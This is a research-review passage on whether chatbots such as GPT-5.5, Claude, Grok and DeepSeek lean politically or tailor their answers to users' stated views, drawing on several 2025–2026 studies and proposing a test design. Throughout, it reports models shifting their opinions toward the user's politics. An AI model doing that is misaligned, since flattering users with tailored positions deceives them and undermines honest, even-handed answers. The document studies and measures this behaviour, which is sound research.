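GPT-5.5 leans liberal by default and also shifts its answers toward the user's politics. It scored 6.79 when it knew nothing about the user, 8.40 with strong liberals and 4.82 with strong conservatives. The 3.58-point gap between the two groups is twice the distance from its default score to the midpoint of the scale. Strong conservatives still did not get conservative answers on average, because GPT-5.5's replies to them were a mix of liberal, neutral and conservative positions.

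GPT's answers moved 1.6 points for strong liberals and 2.0 for strong conservatives, a much more even shift than in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, where models moved mainly for conservatives. The comparison is rough because GPT's default score comes only from first replies, while the other two averages include replies given under pressure. The evidence that GPT followed its users is stronger, since the pattern holds even if every refusal receives whichever extreme score would weaken it most.

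Claude took a position in 35% of its replies to strong conservatives and 3% of its replies to everyone else. Extreme demands might explain part of this difference. When the strongly conservative user said they wanted an abortion ban with no exceptions, every one of Claude's replies argued for exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. But Claude rarely took a position with the strongly liberal user, whose demand that abortion be "legal, full stop" was just as absolute. Claude's behaviour clearly differed by user, but it took too few positions to show whether they moved toward the user's own.

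Similar doubts apply to DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok, which refused at least three-quarters of the time. Their average scores are based on a minority of replies, which may not be typical. Timoneda therefore estimated the gap for users who would have got an answer whichever side they took. This estimate assumes that switching users from one side to the other could turn refusals into answers or answers into refusals, but not both. On that assumption, the gap between strong liberals and strong conservatives was at least 7.8 points for DeepSeek, 3.3 for Grok and 1.2 for Mistral. Without it, there were so many refusals that the results would be consistent with almost any pattern.

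A system could express an opinion earlier in the conversation and still refuse to answer the direct question. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda scored the systems' replies while users were still explaining their views. DeepSeek's replies to the user's final statement averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. Even Gemma at first leaned toward the views of strong liberal users, reaching 7.03, before it returned to the middle and then refused to answer the direct question.

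### When the topic changes

The systems' behavior varied across disputed issues. DeepSeek refused only 35% of the time on Catalan independence, and its average score ranged from 1.74 for strong supporters of Spanish unity to 9.81 for strong supporters of independence. This is firmer evidence that its answers move with the user than its abortion scores are, because the shift remains even under the worst assumptions about the refusals. Claude refused almost everyone. Grok answered strong unionists 56% of the time and strong supporters of independence 5% of the time, and gave unionist answers to both groups.

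On climate change, most of the systems' answers changed little with the user's views. For GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral, the average answers to strong sceptics and to users who strongly accepted the science differed by less than 0.2 points. Grok averaged 6.78 for strong sceptics and 8.35 for strong accepters, compared with 9.64 when it had no information about the user. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptical users, Grok agreed with them outright.

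When Gemma took a position on climate change, it nearly always endorsed the consensus, but it took one in only a little over half of its replies to sceptics. Scoring those refusals at 5 would raise its apparent shift toward the user from 0.20 to 0.69 points for each step on the five-step range of user views. On abortion, the same scoring would reduce DeepSeek's shift from 1.53 points per step to 0.36.

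All six systems condemned Nazism, including to a user who said that history had judged the Nazis too harshly. On pineapple pizza, all six moved toward the user's taste. Claude's average score, for example, was 4.5 for people who disliked pineapple and 8.2 for people who loved it. Timoneda concludes that the systems' political restraint is a policy rather than an inability to adapt to the user. The pizza results show that the systems can adapt, but not that a developer deliberately chose each pattern of restraint, since training can also produce such differences unintentionally.

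Using models as judges adds some uncertainty to all these scores. The two judges agreed 93.9% of the time on whether a reply took a position, refused or presented one side as simply correct, and the main results hold with either judge alone. But both judges were also among the systems tested. When a system answered "Yes" to whether Nazism was evil, one judge often scored the answer 5 and the other 0, because neither was given the question. Timoneda corrected these scores to 10. The human check covered only abortion answers from an earlier GPT model that never argued for restrictions, so it tested only the liberal half of the scale.

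The judges' disagreements matter most for a question about gun control that followed the abortion conversation. Grok was the only system whose answers on guns moved toward the political side suggested by the user's views on abortion. But the judges' scores on this question correlated at only 0.40, and Grok's result was no longer statistically significant when Claude was the only judge. The result is weak evidence that a model that moves toward a user's views on one topic will also move toward their side on another.

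### Two releases of Grok

Timoneda had also run the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. With refusals scored at 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. The small difference suggests that little had changed.

Among answers that took a position, Grok 3's averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3's answers to strong liberals scored between 3.9 and 4.7, depending on how often the user had pressed for an answer, while its answers averaged 3.58 for moderate conservatives and 0.83 for strong conservatives. Grok 4.3 had stopped moving toward liberals but still moved toward strong conservatives. It was also more willing to answer conservatives.

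This comparison relies on one judge and, for some types of user, very few answers. For example, Grok 3 took a position with strong conservatives only twice. The February conversations also had no group in which the user revealed nothing, so Timoneda could not measure how much Grok's baseline lean had changed along with its response to users.

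## Can a measured lean be partly sycophancy, and how can a test separate them?

Treating s(0) as the lean assumes that a question without a biography gives the model no information about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel dispute this. Ordinary users rarely ask a chatbot a multiple-choice question about gun control, but researchers often do, so a model might infer from the format alone that a researcher is asking and give the answer it predicts a researcher would like. Some of the lean that questionnaires have recorded since 2023 would then be sycophancy toward the researchers running them.

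### Changing only the asker

In April 2026 Törnberg and Schimmel put three sets of questions to six models from five developers. They used the 62 Political Compass statements, 25 questions from a political typology quiz by the American pollster Pew Research Center, and 1,540 questions from Pew's regular surveys, for which they knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. All six models leaned left on all three sets when the prompt contained no information about the asker.

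The researchers then asked the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most, plus the other two sets, under six conditions. One used the default prompt, and the other five added a single sentence before the question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The questions and answer options stayed the same. The two rounds together produced 30,990 responses.

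They scored each survey answer by its Wasserstein distance from each party's answers, which measures how far the party's members would have to move, on average, to match it. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose". Democrats split 60%, 30%, 10% and 0% across them, and Republicans 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If the model picks "strongly favour", 30% of Democrats would have to move one step and 10% two steps, an average of 0.5 steps per Democrat. Republicans would have to move 2.0 steps on average. Dividing by three, the longest possible move, gives distances of 0.17 and 0.67, so this answer counts as closer to the Democrats.

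By default, 70–77% of answers to the 500 questions were closer to the Democrats, depending on the model. This rose to 85–93% when the models were answering a progressive Democrat and fell to 14–43% when they were answering a conservative Republican. On the Political Compass, five of the six models moved from left to right of centre for the conservative. GPT-4o stayed on the left, moving from −1.12 to −0.50 on a scale from −2 to 2. Repeat runs of the survey questions gave much the same results.

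A default score therefore poorly predicts what a conservative user will read. The bolder claim is that the default score itself results partly from sycophancy.

### Does the default prompt imply a left-leaning asker?

Törnberg and Schimmel tested this with the 30 most partisan survey questions. Before answering each question, the model had to identify the option the asker wanted to hear. Under the default prompt, the models named the option Democrats favour 75% of the time and the one Republicans favour 11% of the time. They named the Democratic option 87% of the time when the asker was a progressive Democrat and 19% of the time when the asker was a conservative Republican. Their guesses about an unknown asker were therefore similar to their guesses about a progressive.

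But the lean could also cause the guess. A model that treats the Democratic option as the better answer may predict that a researcher wants to hear it, just as people tend to assume that sensible strangers agree with them. The model gave its guess and its own answer in the same reply, so the experiment can't show which produced the other. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that a model's account of its reasoning may not match the computation behind its answers.

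The models' descriptions of the asker fit the theory less well. In 94% of 353 descriptions, the models mentioned a researcher, a pollster or someone similar, usually citing the multiple-choice format. But the average ideology of this imagined person was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost in the middle. Accommodating a near-centrist would not by itself move a model's answers far to the left.

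A more direct check is to replace the researcher with a different asker. In a smaller experiment on the same 30 questions, the asker was an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework or a retiree with a mailed survey. If the default answers were aimed at a left-leaning academic, these askers should have pulled them well toward the centre. Compared with the default, the average distance from Democrats rose by 0.035 for the ordinary American and 0.032 for the retiree, and fell by 0.008 for the student, while it rose by 0.469 for the conservative Republican. Much of the lean therefore remains with these three askers. The test is imperfect because "retiree" may have a slight conservative association and two of the three descriptions still mention a survey.

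Some differences between models don't show in the averages. This table gives each model's distance from Democrats on the 30 questions, where lower numbers mean closer answers.

| Model | No information | Three non-partisan askers, averaged | Progressive Democrat | Conservative Republican | Two partisan askers, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.172 | 0.277 | 0.186 | 0.816 | 0.501 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.216 | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.748 | 0.458 |
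| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.258 | 0.302 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.424 |
| GPT-4o | 0.276 | 0.282 | 0.188 | 0.645 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.297 | 0.257 | 0.189 | 0.804 | 0.497 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.313 | 0.293 | 0.222 | 0.653 | 0.438 |

GPT-5 provides the strongest support for the theory that a measured lean can be partly sycophancy. Its answers moved 0.105 away from Democrats when the asker was an ordinary civilian, so some of its default lean may come from the kind of asker it infers when none is described. Answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini moved slightly toward Democrats.

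The table also shows how much a ranking of models depends on who is asking. Under the default prompt, GPT-5 is closer to Democrats than GPT-4o (0.172 against 0.276), so a standard audit would call it more left-wing. With the non-partisan askers, the two are almost level. Averaged over the two partisan askers, the order reverses (0.501 for GPT-5 against 0.417 for GPT-4o), because GPT-5 moves much further for the conservative. Suppose some of a company's users say nothing about politics, and the rest are split equally between progressives and conservatives who say so. If more than about 55% of users revealed a side, GPT-5's answers would be further from Democrats on average than GPT-4o's. A buyer who chose GPT-4o to get less left-wing answers could then get more left-wing answers than GPT-5 would have given. The exact crossover means little, though, because these figures come from only 30 questions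 chosen for being partisan.

### What the asymmetry can and can't show

Törnberg and Schimmel also find the eightfold larger shift for the conservative hard to reconcile with a fixed political position. The difference rules out a model that gives everyone the same answer, but not a real lean combined with sycophancy, because a model that starts on the left has to shift further to match a conservative's views. For example, a model with a default score of −4 that answers progressives at −7 and conservatives at +7 shifts 3 points for progressives and 11 for conservatives, even though both scores are equally far from zero.

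*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* makes the same point about role instructions. A model that starts off-centre can move further toward one side but end up closer to its target on the other, and the paper attributes conflicting results in earlier audits to this effect. There is also a limit to how closely answers can match Democrats' views, because Democrats disagree among themselves and a single answer can't match all of them. GPT-5's answers were already slightly closer to Democrats by default than when a progressive asked.

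The correlation of 0.80 between a model's default lean and its rightward shift has similar problems. With six models, it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The shift is also the conservative score minus the default score, so the default score enters both measures. If a model's default answers happened to come out a little too far left, both its lean and its shift would look bigger. In the 30-question table, the default distance correlates with the size of the shift at −0.83, but with the final distance for the conservative at only −0.55, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship with six models. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that limited room to move would also predict their correlation. They use it to argue against the idea that models resist conservatives, a purpose it suits better.

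The models could also read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to play a role. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the default prompt contains no such instruction and the models still expected it to call for a Democratic answer, so the sentence probably updates an expectation they already had. This is evidence of how the models treat the default prompt, but not of how they read the sentence.

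A stronger reply comes from another condition in the same experiment, in which the user says, "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes." This names a conservative think tank and is hard to mistake for an instruction to play a role. The models still moved right, though less than they did for the self-described Republican. A researcher from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, moved them much less. So the models still accommodate the user somewhat when the wording isn't ambiguous. The Heritage researcher may have moved them less than the Republican did because role-play inflated the Republican result, or just because an employer is a weaker signal than a declared party.

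### When one side's users get more agreement

A lean can also look like sycophancy when a user argues for a position the model already held. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, separated the user's politics from the position the user defended. Language models played users with five political outlooks, from radical left to radical right, and debated the Political Compass statements with four open models for five turns. In one version of the experiment, each kind of user defended both sides of every statement. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user might oppose it because it expands the state.

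A panel of models judged whether each reply challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified the user's argument, and Elbouanani and colleagues counted accepting or amplifying it as adoption. By the final turn, the tested models had adopted 68.4% of arguments for progressive positions and 26.7% of arguments for conservative ones, as a left lean would produce. But a lean toward certain positions can't explain why adoption also varied with the user's politics when the position stayed the same. When users defended a conservative position, the models adopted the argument 37.0% of the time for left-wing users and 10.8% for radical-right users.

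The model appears more willing to go along with one side's users, but the arguments differed as well as the users. The instructions for radical-right users allowed authoritarian and ethnonationalist reasoning, which a model may reject no matter who offers it. The gap between left-wing and ordinary right-wing users was 13.6 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Even in that less extreme comparison, the model could infer the user's politics only from the arguments. To isolate the effect of the user's identity, a researcher would have to attach the same argument, word for word, to different stated identities.

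The pattern remained when two opposing users took part in the same conversation. In debates reconstructed from the website Debate.org, the models preferred the left-wing participant in 61% of eligible comparisons and the right-wing participant in 33%. A model that only agreed with the current speaker should have shown a weaker preference. However, these debaters chose their own positions, so their positions mostly matched their politics.

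The gap also depends on training text. Elbouanani and colleagues trained some copies of Qwen3-8B on 52,304 political articles from Wikipedia and others on Grokipedia's articles about the same subjects. After training on Wikipedia, adoption was 13.1 points higher for left-wing users than for right-wing ones. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points lower, which is indistinguishable from no gap. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap was 8.6 points after Wikipedia and 0.1 after Grokipedia. Feng and colleagues had shown that partisan text can move a model's own position. In this experiment, the training text changed whose arguments the model accepted.

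This seems to conflict with Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that their models moved mostly for conservatives, partly because adoption measures where a model ends up, while their study measured how far it moved. Suppose a model starts at −4 and talks to a progressive at −7 and a conservative at +7. If it moves to −5 for the progressive and +2 for the conservative, it has moved six times as far for the conservative but still agrees more with the progressive.

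That can't be the whole explanation, because Elbouanani and colleagues also looked at models that initially disagreed with the user. Left-wing users still changed these models' answers more often than right-wing users did, by 9.4 points. The kind of cue probably matters. Törnberg and Schimmel's askers gave a label and no argument, whereas the users in Elbouanani's study argued for five turns without giving a label. Fu and colleagues found that the models most responsive to labels tended to be the least responsive to opinions. A model can give conservative answers to someone who says they are conservative and still rarely change its answer in response to conservative arguments. Törnberg and Schimmel also tested different models from Elbouanani and colleagues, so nobody has yet shown both asymmetries in the same model.

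### What the OpenAI and Anthropic tests vary

Two developers have published their own tests of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The five prompts on each topic range from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. The user doesn't say who they are in any of the published examples, but slanted wording strongly suggests their politics.

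A grading model marks replies down for dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, offering political opinions as its own, covering one side selectively or refusing without good reason. A model that agreed with everyone would score badly, because it would amplify both liberal and conservative slants. OpenAI found that its models were least objective when responding to charged liberal prompts.

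The overall score still doesn't separate a lean from sycophancy. It runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't show whether a model favours the left or the right, so a model that always favoured liberals and one that favoured whoever was asking could get the same score. The five versions are also different questions. On immigration, one is about why conservatives oppose arrivals at the southern border and another is about the costs of an open border, so good answers would differ for reasons unrelated to the user.

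Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that request opposite sides of an issue, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. The prompts in each pair differ mainly in the side requested. The main score is the percentage of pairs in which both replies are about equally helpful. According to the accompanying *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader judges compliance without regard to whether the model seems to agree with what it wrote.

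A model that agreed with everyone could therefore score very well on Anthropic's even-handedness test if it argued each side equally well. That is appropriate when a user requests an essay, but the test also includes opinion questions of the form "would you support…", where a warm yes to both sides could count as equally helpful. Anthropic separately measures how often replies acknowledge opposing views, and a model that only agreed would do poorly on that measure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, yet on Törnberg and Schimmel's 30 questions its distance from Democrats rose from 0.173 for a progressive asker to 0.675 for a conservative one. The setups differ, since Anthropic included its standing instructions to Claude and Törnberg and Schimmel used none, but a high score on the first test evidently doesn't guarantee that answers will change little between askers on the second.

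Evasive replies are another difficulty. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as an alternative grader, sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one reply said only that the issue was complex, whereas Claude failed such pairs.

### A test that separates lean from sycophancy

The evidence above suggests the following design:

1. Ask each question in the same words with no information about the user, then as several non-partisan people, then as left-wing and right-wing users. Include moderate and strong partisans, since the most extreme label doesn't always produce the largest shift.
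2. Put the identity in its own sentence, such as "I'm a conservative", and the question in the next. This makes it harder to mistake for a role instruction.
3. In a separate set of prompts, give the same argument word for word to users with different identities. This separates a reaction to the person from a reaction to the reasons, which Elbouanani and colleagues could not do.
4. Let the model answer at a normal length, then record which side it favours as well as whether it mentions both.
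5. Report refusals for each kind of user, and leave them out of the average position.
6. Publish the lean and the span as separate numbers, with the scores for each asker behind them.

The fourth step matters because the format can create much of an apparent lean. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, re-ran a Washington Post test that had limited chatbots to 30 words. The newspaper had found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. The figure fell to 62% without the word limit, 34% without any of the newspaper's style instructions, and 15.8% when the post also excluded questions on which one side's answer had little support in its own party. But when the post scored the remaining answers for any preference, 72.6% still favoured the left to some degree. Most of the answers presented both sides and then favoured one.

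If a model gives non-partisan askers the same answers it gives by default, its lean is unlikely to come from tailoring answers to a presumed researcher. If the answers differ, as GPT-5's did, the difference roughly estimates how much the default prompt contributed to the score. No prompt is perfectly neutral, so a range of scores across several ordinary askers measures the lean better than any single score.
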